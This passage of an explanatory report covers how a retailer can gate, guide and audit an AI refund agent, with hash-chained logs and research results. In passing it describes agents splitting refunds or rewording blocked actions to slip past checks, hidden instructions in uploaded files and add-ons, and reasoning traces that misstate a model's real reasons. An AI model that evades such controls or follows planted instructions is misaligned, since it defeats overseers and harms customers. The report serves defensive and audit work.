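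The rule language has to suit the limits. Checking the £150 limit requires only the current call, while checking the 90-day and daily limits also requires a record of earlier calls. Open Policy Agent, an open-source rule engine, evaluates each request on its own. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) tested it and found that it could approximate limits based on history only when other software kept the totals and supplied them. The surrounding software therefore has to keep those totals up to date.

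Other languages have built-in support for time periods. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes rules for controlling staff spending on AI models. Each rule reads almost like a sentence: when spending in a category passes a threshold within a period, take these actions. One example sends a warning at 90% of the allowance and blocks spending at 100%. The retailer could copy this with an alert at £18,000. In the paper's system, new rules are active by default, because a limit that someone forgot to switch on would fail without any sign.

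*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets a rule describe a whole sequence of tool calls. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". A list of permitted tools would allow the agent to send any amount to anyone. A Sapien rule makes the agent read the transaction history first, then allows a payment only to a sender and for an amount listed there.

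Because a general assistant's tasks vary, Sapien has a language model write a new policy for each request. That model receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation, which keeps hostile text from influencing the policy. Even assuming an attacker fully controlled the agent, the policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on one set of test tasks and 62–85% on another with longer tasks. The agent completed nearly as many tasks as it did without the policies.

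The retailer needs this less because a refund agent does the same job every day, and Tiffany and colleagues accept that fixed rules suit such agents. Sapien also trusts the user's request by design. Letting a language model write policy from a customer's request is risky, since the customer may be the person the retailer wants to guard against.

Two other designs address how tools work together. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) represents a task as a graph of planned steps and, without using a language model, blocks any call that is outside the plan or out of turn. *ToolGuardian* (2026) examines what each tool actually does before admitting it, because a tool's description may omit side effects. Its rules can also cover combinations of tools. For example, reading customer records and sending email may each be harmless,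 but an agent that does one after the other can leak data.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested the enforcement of written rules in simulated airline and retail customer service, with 1,968 trials per model. In the cases where agents tried to break a rule, enforcement improved compliance without reducing the rate of completed tasks. When the researchers replayed recorded calls, the enforcement gate handled about 24,000 decisions a second, far more than a retailer's refunds would require.

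No standard yet covers all of this. Surapani and colleagues found in August 2026 that work on agents' identities was advancing, but that no common specification required every call to pass through an independent check. A retailer that changes its agent supplier may therefore have to rebuild its check, so it should keep a plain-language version of its rules that doesn't depend on any product.

### What the Aegis test can show

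*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes and evaluates an open-source gate that intercepts an agent's tool calls. The gate extracts all the text in a call's arguments, however deeply nested, and compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks. It then applies the deployer's own rules. It allows low-risk calls, blocks those that break a rule, and holds high-risk ones for a person to review.

The researchers selected 48 attacks from known techniques, and Aegis blocked all of them. It wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. A language model often takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so a customer wouldn't notice the added delay.

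The delay is the most useful of these results because it shows that checking every call can be fast. However, the researchers ran Aegis locally. A refund gate that looks up an order and two running totals in other systems would take longer, though probably still far less time than the model takes.

The attack result is much weaker evidence. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample of all attacks, a gate that misses 6% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of blocking all 48. They weren't a random sample, because they came from known categories that the patterns target, such as database commands hidden in ordinary input. An attacker who has studied the gate would try something else. None of the 48 was a refund that broke a business rule, so the test doesn't show whether Aegis would enforce the retailer's limits.

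The false-positive rate depends heavily on the mix of calls. All six false positives were legitimate database queries containing the word OR, which also appears in a common attack. An agent that writes many of its own database queries might trigger this error often, while one that writes none would avoid it. If the 500 calls are treated as a random sample, six errors are compatible with a true rate between about 0.4% and 2.6%.

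A later paper, *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), shares two authors with the first. It acknowledges that the evidence comes from its authors' own tool and calls for independent replication. It adds that Aegis records which component made a call but only part of the delegation chain behind it. Aegis also can't stop calls that bypass its software, which is a good reason to keep the payment credential in the gate.

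A retailer would have to change how Aegis holds calls for review. The agent stops completely while it waits for a reviewer, and the wait times out after five minutes. That may suit an engineer watching a screen, but a customer who writes at midnight needs the case to stay open until morning.

### Guiding a procedure instead of checking a call

A gate checks one action at a time, but some policies require several steps in the right order. A telephone company's agent may have to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to try, and confirm the result before changing anything on the account. If the agent skips the diagnosis, the gate detects the omission only when the agent tries to change the account, and may never detect it if the agent makes no change.

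PolicyGuide, a system by Kang and colleagues, converts the written policy into a graph of steps. Before the agent answers each customer message, a second language model, the verifier, compares the conversation with the graph. The verifier finds the first step that the agent hasn't completed and sends the agent instructions for what to do next. Ordinary software stores the current position in the graph, so the agent doesn't have to keep track of it.

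The researchers tested PolicyGuide on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier. They measured the share of tasks the agent completed correctly in all four attempts. Their comparison included an unguided agent and PolicyGuard, a checker that examines only calls that would change a record.

| Domain | Unguided | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
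| Airline | 46% | 58% | 62% |
| Retail | 60% | 61% | 61% |
| Telecom | 19% | 20% | 61% |

The average across the three domains rose from 42% without guidance to 62% with PolicyGuide. Most of the gain came from telecom, where the order of steps matters most. The researchers classed 54% of the telecom policy's requirements as dependent on order, compared with 3.6% of the retail policy's. The small retail gain wasn't statistically significant, so an online shop has little reason, based on these results, to expect a large improvement from PolicyGuide.

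An agent can reach the right result without following the required steps. In a separate check of 160 telecom runs, the researchers counted those that reached the right result and followed every required step. PolicyGuide did both in 56.2% of runs, the unguided agent in 17.5% and PolicyGuard in 13.1%. Even with PolicyGuide, over two-fifths of runs reached the wrong result or missed a required step.

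The researchers also tested putting the graph in the agent's instructions. On a smaller set of 40 retail tasks, this lowered the share completed in all four attempts from 58% to 35%, while using the external verifier raised it to 73%. In this test, a clearer procedure was of little use without something outside the agent to track its progress.

PolicyGuide also made customers who invented reasons for a change less likely to succeed, cutting their success rate from 20% of attempts to 8.7%. It costs about $0.40 per conversation. A stronger agent may gain less from it. In the airline tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72% without guidance and 78% with it.

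Most of PolicyGuide's guidance is advisory, so it can't replace a gate. It removes the first unauthorised change that the agent attempts after a customer's message, but if the agent immediately tries again, the second attempt goes through. The verifier can also make mistakes, and if it stops working, the agent carries on without it. A retailer using both would put the spending limits in a strict gate and use PolicyGuide for the conversation.

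In the headphones case, the graph could require the agent to check whether an item is faulty before applying any time limit. The verifier could then correct the agent before the agent refused the claim. But the verifier might misread the customer's message in the same way as the agent. And if the retailer's policy omitted the rule on faulty goods, a graph built from that policy would probably omit it too.

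### What a gate misses

A permitted call can rest on a wrong fact. If a customer who just dislikes the headphones writes 24 days after delivery and the agent records a fault, the £84 refund passes every check in the pseudocode. The retailer could make the agent state a reason with each refund, but the reason would come from the same model that misread the message. Surapani and colleagues warn that rules can end up relying on information produced by the model they govern. The gate can check the delivery date against the courier's records, but it can't check whether the headphones are faulty.

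An agent can also split a large request into small ones. After the gate holds the £210 refund for the coffee machine, the agent might try £150 and then £60. Both calls pass, because each is within the limit, together they equal the price, and the customer has had no other refunds. The retailer set its limit at £150 per case, but the pseudocode applies it to each call. The rule should be:

```
IF earlier refunds on this case + amount > £150              -> HOLD
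```

The total should also include vouchers and anything else of value that the agent gives the customer. The message the gate returns after stopping a call also matters. Sapien returns an explanation so that the agent can correct itself, which helps when the agent has used the wrong order number. When a refund is too large, an explanation might prompt the agent to look for a way around the limit, so it is safer to tell it only that an employee will decide.

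Splitting is harder to control when the agent gathers information instead of paying money. Several permitted lookups may together reveal something that no single one would, such as when a customer is away from home. Surapani and colleagues found no existing mechanism that limits the combined use of information to what the original task needs.

The gate doesn't check the promises an agent makes to customers. An agent can write "your £210 refund is on its way" while the refund call is waiting for approval, or offer a longer guarantee than the retailer provides. The retailer can reduce premature refund messages by having the payment system send confirmations, and by searching the agent's outgoing messages for amounts that don't match a completed refund. That search would miss a vague assurance such as "we'll make sure you aren't out of pocket".

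Checking calls also fails to catch the wrongful refusal in the headphones case, because that case involves no refund call. Tiffany and colleagues write that their own system provides safety, meaning that it prevents unauthorised calls, but not liveness, which would mean ensuring that required actions happen. Their example is an attack that persuades an agent to refuse its task, but a simple misreading has the same effect.

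The retailer can bring refusals within the gate's reach by turning them into tool calls. The agent already writes an outcome to the retailer's records when it closes a case. The retailer can require it to make that call before it tells the customer about a refusal, and add a rule:

```
WHEN the refund agent calls close_case(outcome, reason):

  IF outcome = refused AND customer's messages mention a fault -> HOLD
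```

The gate can find such messages with the same phrase search that the refusal alarm uses, and it would hold the headphones refusal for an employee.

This rule also has gaps. The agent might refuse in conversation without making the call, so the retailer also needs a daily list of conversations that ended with no recorded outcome. The phrase search may miss a customer who writes only that "the left side has gone quiet".

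## What the audit trail must record

When a wrongful refusal gets past the gate, the retailer can find and correct it only from its records. Suppose the headphones customer complains three weeks later. Asking the agent what it did is of little use, because the model would generate a new answer from whatever text it received. Rerunning the case is also unreliable, since a language model can respond differently to the same message and its supplier may have changed it since then. The employee handling the complaint needs an audit trail, a preserved record that lets someone reconstruct the case and check it against the rules.

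A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to judge what happened and who was responsible. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues argue that accountability is impossible without auditability.

### Five questions and a five-part verdict

An auditor who examines the refusal has to establish what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. Nian and colleagues combine the answers into a verdict with five parts:

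V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

- s is the action under audit, here the refusal of a refund on order 4471.
- c is the context: the customer reported a fault, 24 days had passed since delivery, and no employee approved the refusal.
- ν is "comply" or "violate" under a stated policy. Here it is "violate".
- r is the component, or chain of components, responsible for the action. Here it starts with the refund agent and leads back to the retailer.
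- σ is whatever protects the record from alteration, such as a digital signature.

Any one of these can be missing while the other four are present. In the paper's example of missing context, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent behaved properly throughout or found a way around the check.

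The paper gives each question at least one measure of how well a record can answer it.

| Auditor's question | Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Action coverage | The share of relevant actions that appear in the record |
| What happened? | Record fidelity | The average share of necessary fields that the record keeps for each action it contains |
| In what context? | Lifecycle coverage | The share of the phases of a case, such as an approval or a retry, that the record shows |
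| Did it comply? | Policy decidability | The share of rules for which the record gives a definite answer |
| Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness | The share of relevant actions that an auditor can trace through the whole delegation chain |
| Can the evidence be trusted? | Integrity strength | The level of protection against tampering, from none to signed |

Suppose four of the agent's actions matter in the headphones case: checking the customer's identity, looking up the order, closing the case and sending the refusal. A log that omits the message to the customer has an action coverage of 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. Suppose an auditor also needs the caller, arguments, result and time to reconstruct each action. If the log keeps only the caller and the time, its record fidelity is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. A log could reach 100% coverage by listing the name of every tool the agent called, without showing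 what the agent asked for or received.

Lifecycle coverage has a similar weakness, because a missing phase may contain one step or a thousand. The paper therefore adds a "gap burden", the number of steps or the amount of time that the record leaves out. For attribution, it measures how far back along the chain an auditor can get on average. If the retailer's agent works through a supervisor's account, for example, the trail ends at the supervisor.

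A deployer sets a threshold for each measure, and a case counts as auditable if its record meets every threshold. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set the thresholds, and they have not audited any single deployed system on all five dimensions. The framework is therefore more useful for deciding what evidence to collect than for certifying that a log is good enough.

Averages could also mislead a retailer. If it can use the record to check whether the agent followed 19 of its 20 rules, policy decidability is 95%, but the remaining rule might be the one on faulty goods. Action coverage is hard to calculate too, because missed actions aren't in the log. The retailer would have to compare the log with another system's records, such as the chat system's list of conversations.

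### How one missing field defeats the log

The framework's main formal result concerns rules that software can check from recorded fields. If a rule requires a field that is missing from every relevant entry, the rule is undecidable from the record, however many other events the log contains. This follows from the paper's definition, which calls a rule decidable only if the relevant entries together contain every field it requires.

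In the headphones case, the retailer may refuse a refund only if the customer's time for claiming one has run out. To check whether this rule was followed, an auditor needs the customer's reason for the return and the delivery date.

| Customer's reason | Claim 10 days after delivery | Claim 24 days after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Change of mind | Refusal wrong | Refusal allowed |
| Fault | Refusal wrong | Refusal wrong |

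An auditor cannot tell whether the refusal was lawful from a log that omits the customer's reason, even if the log records the delivery date, the price, every tool call and the gate's decision, all timed to the millisecond. The refusal was lawful if the customer disliked the colour but unlawful if the headphones had stopped working, and this log would be identical in both cases. More entries would not help if they were also the same in both.

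Omitting the delivery date causes the same problem. If the logged reason is a change of mind, the refusal was allowed 24 days after delivery but not 10 days after. The log must also include the date for fault claims, because the longer period for faulty goods ends too.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this argument. If the same records fit one history in which a claim is true and another in which it is false, an auditing method that never returns a wrong verdict has to return "undecidable".

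The two papers lead to different conclusions in some cases. If the delivery date shows that the customer wrote after 10 days, the refusal was wrong whatever the reason, so an auditor could reach a verdict without knowing the reason. The definition in *Auditable Agents* would still make the rule undecidable because a required field is missing. That definition is stricter than necessary here, but it is easier to automate because software only has to check which fields are present.

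A case that the records can't settle isn't proof of a violation. In one of Zhao's invented examples, a company loses an hour of its approval log while moving its storage, and an email from that hour has no recorded approval, though it may have been approved. Zhao recommends reporting the lost log as a failing in its own right and naming the record that would have settled the question, so that the company knows what to keep next time. A retailer can also ask the customer what was wrong with the headphones.

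A field with the wrong contents can do more harm than a missing one. If the retailer records only the agent's classification, the log will wrongly give the customer's reason as "change of mind". Software that checks this reason and the 24 days since delivery against the policy will then mark the refusal as compliant. The record needs to include the customer's own words, stored by the chat system before the agent interprets them.

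### What to store and why

For each of its rules, the retailer can list the facts someone would need to check that the agent followed it. For a refund agent, the list is roughly as follows.

| Field | What to store | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's words | Every message and attachment, as the chat system received it | What did the customer report and ask for? |
| Identity check | The details the customer gave, the account they matched and the result | Was this the right customer? |
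| Data retrieved | Each value the agent received, its source, and any lookup that returned nothing | What facts did the agent have? |
| Versions | The model, instructions, returns policy and gate rules in force, and who approved them | Which rules applied, and who introduced them? |
| Tool calls | The exact arguments and the other system's response | What did the agent try to do, and did it work? |
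| Gate decision | Allow, block or hold, with the rule that decided it | Did the limits work as intended? |
| Retries | Every failed, blocked or repeated call, linked to the first attempt | Did the agent pay twice or work around a block? |
| Approvals | Who approved which action, when, and what they saw | Did a person take part in the decision? |
| Delegation chain | Each person, agent and service through which authority passed | On whose behalf did the agent act? |
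| Message sent | The exact text that reached the customer | What did the retailer tell the customer? |
| Final state | The order, payment and case status, read from those systems afterwards | What actually changed? |

The record of retrieved data should include failed lookups, because an agent may act without information it needs. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested ten combinations of models and the software around them, and found that agents may still take an action when researchers withhold the decisive evidence for it. Agents reacted more strongly when the requester contradicted the evidence than when the evidence was absent. If the order system returns no delivery date and the agent refuses the refund anyway, the empty field in the record is the best clue to what went wrong.

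A version number has to let the retailer find the exact text that was in force, since the returns policy may have changed several times by the time a customer complains. It should also let the retailer find who approved that text. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an audit trail as linking technical decisions with the people who own and approve them. If someone deleted the rule on faulty goods in August, the retailer needs to know who approved that edit.

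Even if the audit trail records the right version of the rules, the model may not have received every rule in it. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the agent's software may replace earlier text with a summary that leaves out a rule. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes records that would reveal this by listing the rules each summary should keep. Refund conversations are usually short, but the retailer can still record which rules accompanied each request to the model.

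For each tool call, the retailer should record both the action the agent proposed and the action that took place. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) gives these separate fields in its design for an agent's event log. The two differ if, for example, the agent proposes a £210 refund for the coffee machine and the employee who reviews it pays £150. The design also records an action's effects separately from the agent's account of them, so the retailer should read the final state from the payment and order systems.

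An approval must identify exactly what the person approved. Zhao gives the example of an agent that emails a document after someone clicks "confirm" in its chat window. The agent's log shows the click, but company policy requires an approval, recorded in a separate system, that names the recipient and the attachment. That system contains no such approval. For the coffee machine refund, the approval should name the order and the amount, and the approval system should write the entry. Even then, the record can't show how carefully the employee considered the refund.

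If a record doesn't mention an approval, the case may not have needed one, or the approval may not have been logged. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their lifecycle measure doesn't distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that explicit markers for the start and end of each phase may be necessary. A simple version for the retailer could be to write "approval: not required" in the record.

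The delegation chain shows where authority came from, which isn't always where the information came from. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping the two separate. Authority passes from the customer and the retailer to the main agent, then to any agents that help it, and finally to systems such as the payment service. Information can enter from anywhere, including those systems. If a customer uploads a receipt that contains hidden instructions, the delegation chain may look normal, and the retailer would discover the cause only by tracing the agent's action back to the receipt.

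The retailer can't anticipate every rule that someone will later want to check, so it should store facts as well as the results of its own checks. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tested summaries of 900 agent runs and found that this kind of record can be useful for policies written afterwards.

### A sample record of the wrongful refusal

The record below covers the version of the headphones case in which the headphones are faulty. In this example, the refusal happened before the retailer added a gate rule to hold refusals that mention a fault. The name in brackets after each event is the system that wrote the entry.

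```
CASE C-20931          Order 4471          Opened 1 Oct 2026, 19:42:07

VERSIONS IN FORCE
  Model            supplier's model, release 6.1
  Instructions     v31, approved by head of customer service, 14 Aug
  Returns policy   v12, approved by legal team, 1 June
  Gate rules       v9, approved by head of payments, 2 Sept

DELEGATION CHAIN
  Customer 5518 -> retailer -> refund agent 02 -> order and case systems
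  Credential valid for this case only; cancelled 19:42:31

EVENTS
  1  19:42:07  Message received                          [chat system]
       "Order 4471, (email address). My headphones have stopped
       working and I don't want them any more. Can I send them back?"

  2  19:42:10  verify_customer(email address, order 4471)
       Result: both match account 5518                   [account system]

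  3  19:42:12  get_order(4471)
       Result: no response after 5 seconds               [gate]

  4  19:42:17  get_order(4471), retry of event 3
       Result: headphones, £84, delivered 7 Sept 2026,
       no earlier refunds                                [order system]

  5  19:42:21  Claim classified                          [refund agent]
       Reason: change of mind
       Rules supplied to model: 3.1 change of mind, 3.2 faulty
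       goods, 3.3 late parcels                           [agent software]

  6  19:42:23  Rule applied                              [refund agent]
       Rule 3.1: change-of-mind returns within 14 days
       Days since delivery: 24. Outcome: refuse

  7  19:42:24  close_case(refused, change of mind)
       Gate decision: ALLOW, no rule covers refusals     [gate]
       Approval: not required                            [gate]
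       Result: case closed                               [case system]

8  19:42:27  Message sent                              [chat system]
       "Thanks for getting in touch. We accept returns within 14 days
       of delivery. Your order arrived 24 days ago, so we can't offer
       a refund."

FINAL STATE, READ 19:42:30
  Order 4471: delivered, no return open                  [order system]
  Refunds on order: none                                 [payment system]
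  Case: closed, refused                                  [case system]
```

To find the cause, the employee handling the complaint looks for the earliest entry that conflicts with the facts recorded before it. In event 1, the customer reports a fault. The identity check is correct, and the order lookup fails once but returns the right delivery date on the retry. In event 5, the model misreads the customer's message and the agent classifies the claim as a change of mind, although the message includes "stopped working" and the model had received rule 3.2 on faulty goods.

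Event 7 confirms that no gate rule covered refusals. The retailer therefore needs to correct both the agent's handling of messages like this one and the gap in the gate's rules.

The final message would have looked much the same if the error had started elsewhere. Other entries in the record would have been different.

| What the record would contain | Where the error started |
|---|---|
| Policy v12 has no rule on faulty goods | The retailer's policy |
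| The policy has the rule, but instructions v31 omit it | The agent's instructions |
| The instructions have the rule, but it isn't among those supplied to the model | The software that prepares the model's input |
| The agent records a fault, but the case system stores a change of mind | The tool that closes cases |

Software that checks only the agent's classification and the dates would pass a refusal that a person who read the customer's message would reject. Nian and colleagues restrict their framework to rules that software can check from fields, and they leave rules that depend on meaning as an open problem. Whether the customer was reporting a fault depends on what the message means, so the retailer can't reduce it to a reliable yes-or-no field. If the retailer keeps the message, someone can answer the question later.

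A record like this takes up little space. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 512 bytes per event for their recorder, so eight events would need about 4 kilobytes. At 1,000 cases a day, that comes to roughly 1.5 gigabytes a year, not counting the messages and documents. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes keeping that content in a separate store and putting only a pointer and a hash, a short code that changes if the content does, in the event record. Separate storage also makes it easier to restrict who can read the customers' messages.

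### Why a debugging trace isn't enough

Most software already produces logs, which engineers use to find crashes and slow responses. An ordinary debugging trace of the same case might look like this:

```
19:42:10   verify_customer   OK         0.4 s
19:42:12   get_order         TIMEOUT    5.0 s
19:42:17   get_order         OK         0.4 s
19:42:18   model request     OK         3.1 s    1,912 tokens in, 74 out
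19:42:24   close_case        OK         0.1 s
```

The trace is accurate, and an engineer would notice the slow order lookup and might fix it. But the lookup was unrelated to the refusal, and the trace records the actual mistake as a successful request to the model. It also omits the reason for the return and the delivery date, so nobody could use it to decide whether the refusal was lawful.

This comparison somewhat overstates the audit record's advantage, because specialised tools for monitoring agents can capture much more, including the full text that a model receives and produces. In the headphones case, they might well have captured the customer's message. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that these tools, among them LangSmith and software built on the OpenTelemetry standard, are meant for operators who want to fix their own systems. The tools are designed on the assumption that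 the operator can alter the logs and that nobody else needs to rely on them. A customer in a dispute with the retailer would have to rely on logs that the retailer could have altered.

Long traces can also be difficult to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared a plain text search with queries of their structured records, using artificial agent workloads. Only 1.3% of the text search's results were relevant when they looked for decisions by a policy check, and 7.7% when they looked for delegation between agents. All the results of the structured queries were relevant. A text search for "approved" would also return every customer message containing the word. The researchers created both the workloads and the record format, so the size of the gap may not carry over to a retailer's logs.

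### What draft standards would require

A retailer could comply with the standards now in preparation and still be unable to explain the refusal. In a July 2026 draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, Kasselman (2026) lists seven things that an audit log must record:

- the agent's verified identity
- the user or system on whose behalf it acts, if there is one
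- the tool or resource it uses
- the action it requests and whether the system authorises it
- the time and an identifier that links related events
- any assessment of risk that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access, and the reason

For the headphones, these fields would show that the refund agent, acting for customer 5518, asked to close the case at 19:42:24 and that the gate allowed it. They would not include the reason for the return or the delivery date. Those details are outside the draft's scope, which is whether an agent has permission to act. The refund agent had permission to close the case but was wrong to close it.

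An IETF working group has since adopted a later version. Zhao notes that its seven minimum fields include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. For a refund, the missing argument would be the amount. A separate IETF draft on audit architecture similarly criticizes existing logs for often recording isolated events without consistently showing who delegated a task, what the user wanted or how permissions changed.

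Another standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, will set out common requirements for event logs and a model of the information they hold. It was still a final draft in September 2026, according to Zhao. The EU's AI Act requires automatic event logs for high-risk systems, starting in December 2027 for many of them. An agent that handles ordinary refunds probably isn't high-risk. Zhao also points out that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. The deployer has to add the fields that its own rules depend on.

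Scientists, companies and officials from several countries met in Singapore in May 2026 and agreed on broader guidance for agents. Under its principle of auditability, authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, while it works and afterwards. Developers should build logs of inputs, tool calls, results and outcomes, and a way for users to inspect what an agent did for them. Deployers should adapt the logs to their own use and protect them from tampering. When several agents work together, whoever runs the system that coordinates them should keep their records consistent. The sample record contains everything that developers should log under the guidance except the model's reasoning.

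### Whether to keep the model's reasoning

Many language models generate a passage of reasoning before they answer. In the headphones case, this reasoning trace might read: "The customer no longer wants the item, so this is a change of mind." Under the Singapore guidance, traces should show how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.

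Such a trace could save an investigator time, because the sample record shows that the model misread the message but not why. If the trace referred to the customer no longer wanting the headphones, that would suggest the model gave this phrase more weight than "stopped working". If it mentioned the fault but still applied the 14-day rule, that would suggest a different problem, perhaps a confusing instruction.

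Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their recorder and log only the action that the model proposes. They argue that reasoning traces vary between suppliers and model versions and raise concerns about privacy and intellectual property, and that a supplier's contract may forbid customers to log them. A retailer could overcome some of these practical objections with a suitable contract and strict limits on access.

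A harder problem is that a trace may not describe what produced the answer. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question and, in cases where the hint influenced the model's answer, checking whether the trace mentions it. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which traces mentioned the hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where the model had used it. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) extends the concern to agents. Drawing on 2025 work by Barez and colleagues, it warns that an agent's plan, or its stated reason for using a tool, may be a plausible justification after the fact.

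An agent can also mention the right considerations in its trace without acting on them. *Mind the GAP* defines a warning sign for cases where a model explicitly mentions a risk in its reasoning and makes the forbidden tool call anyway. So a trace that includes the rule on faulty goods doesn't prove that the agent applied it.

The low figure from the hint experiments may not apply to ordinary customer-service work, where nobody plants hints in the questions. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) examines how measurements of faithfulness also vary with the method researchers use to classify traces. It cites Von Arx and Deng of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who argued in August 2025 that traces may be highly informative even if they are unfaithful. Their view is most convincing for difficult tasks that a model can't complete without writing out intermediate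 steps. Sorting one short message into "fault" or "change of mind" isn't such a task, so the trace is probably least dependable at the step where the headphones case goes wrong.

The retailer should also distinguish the trace from the short reason that the agent writes when it closes a case, because the two can differ. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how a model's reasoning can diverge from its final answer. When a customer asks why the retailer refused a refund, the explanation should come from the recorded classification, the rule and the dates, because an employee can check all three against the customer's message but can't check a trace in the same way.

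On balance, a retailer should keep reasoning traces if its contract allows, but treat them only as leads to check. It should store them apart from the main record, label them as the model's output, and base no compliance check on them. An employee who suspects that "I don't want them any more" misled the agent can run the classification many times with and without those words in the message. If the agent recognises the fault far more often without them, they probably contributed to the error.

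## Protecting and keeping the audit trail

The record of the headphones refusal can help the customer only if it still exists, unaltered, when the customer complains. The retailer writes and stores that record, which may prove the retailer wrong, so a customer, a court or the retailer's own auditor needs a way to check that nobody has changed it.

### Who might alter or lose a record

An agent that can edit its own log may damage it by mistake, or because an attacker has hidden instructions in something the agent reads. When Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, they found an add-on containing an instruction to edit the agent's long-term memory file, which could change its later behaviour without anyone noticing. An agent with the same access to its log could alter the record of its own actions. The refund agent should send its log entries to a separate recorder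 that doesn't let it edit them.

An administrator can usually edit the database that holds the log. The manager who approved faulty instructions might want the customer's words "stopped working" deleted, and an intruder with an administrator's password could delete them too.

Suppliers hold parts of the record too. The chat company may have the customer's messages and the payment company may have the refund records, and each may delete its part on its own schedule or when the contract ends. Copying text between systems can also lose information. If an employee pastes the agent's refusal into a complaint ticket, the ticket may lack the time, the case number and the agent's identity.

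### Four levels of protection

Nian and colleagues grade a record's protection on a four-level scale.

| Level | How it works | What someone needs to change an entry unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary editable storage | Permission to edit |
| Append-only | The storage accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to delete or reorder old ones | Control of the storage itself |
| Hash-chained | Each entry's hash depends on the entries before it | The ability to recalculate every later hash |
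| Signed | A secret key produces a signature over one or more entries | The secret key |

Nian and colleagues surveyed earlier approaches to auditing agents and found only two with any protection that would reveal tampering. Aegis, the gate described earlier, reaches the top level of tamper protection by chaining and signing its records, so strong protection is practical. Hashes and signatures can reveal a change but can't restore the original text, so the retailer also needs a backup.

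### How a hash chain exposes a change

A hash function, H, turns any text into a hash, the short code mentioned earlier. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte hash from text of any length, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

The retailer could store a separate hash, H(e), beside each entry e. This would offer little protection, because someone who edited an entry could recalculate its hash, and someone who deleted an entry could delete its hash as well. The hash of each entry therefore has to depend on the entries before it. The recorder can achieve this by joining the previous hash to the new entry before calculating the next hash:

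h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

The symbol ‖ means "joined to", and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Written out for three entries, the last hash is:

h_3 = H(H(H(h_0 ‖ e_1) ‖ e_2) ‖ e_3)

h_3 depends on all three entries, so changing any entry changes h_3. Suppose an administrator replaces the customer's message in entry 2 with "I've gone off these headphones". The four-character hashes below are invented for illustration.

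| Entry | Original content | Stored hash | Hash recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns policy v12 in force | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | "My headphones have stopped working" | a94b | 51f0 |
| 3 | Case closed, refused | 03df | e86a |

An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 51f0 for entry 2, but the log contains a94b. If the administrator has also replaced the stored a94b with 51f0, entry 2 looks correct, but the auditor now gets e86a for entry 3 instead of 03df.

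The administrator can replace that hash too. The formula contains no secret, so anyone who can edit the whole log can recalculate every hash after the altered entry and leave a consistent chain. To detect this, the retailer has to keep a copy of the last hash where the administrator can't change it. If an outside party already holds the original last hash, 03df, a rewritten chain that ends in e86a won't match it.

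A digital signature can do the same job. The recorder signs 03df with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An administrator without the secret key can't sign e86a. But a retailer that controls the key can rewrite the log and sign it again, so a signature alone gives the customer less protection from the retailer than it gives the retailer from its own staff.

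Signing a log late is also a weak remedy. As Nian and colleagues point out, a signature can't show that a record was intact before someone signed it. If the retailer signs its log only after receiving the complaint, the signature can't prove that nobody altered the log during the previous three weeks.

### Proving one entry among a million

A long chain is awkward to check because an auditor would need every entry after the headphones refusal, including those about other customers, to connect it to the latest hash.

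A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, A to D, the recorder hashes each entry, then combines the hashes of A and B into one hash and those of C and D into another. It then combines these two into a single hash, called the root. To prove that B belongs to the tree, the retailer supplies B, the hash of A and the combined hash of C and D. The auditor can then recalculate the root without seeing any other entry.

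Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. For a tree with 1,048,576 (2^20) entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A tree of this size would hold about 131 days of the retailer's records at 1,000 cases a day and eight events per case.

### What Agent Flight Recorder adds and costs

Bindschaedler and colleagues combined these methods in Agent Flight Recorder, the event log mentioned earlier. It chains events as they happen and builds a Merkle tree for each batch (100 events in the main tests). It then chains the trees' roots, so a missing batch leaves a visible break. Finally, it publishes each chained root, but no event content, on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly.

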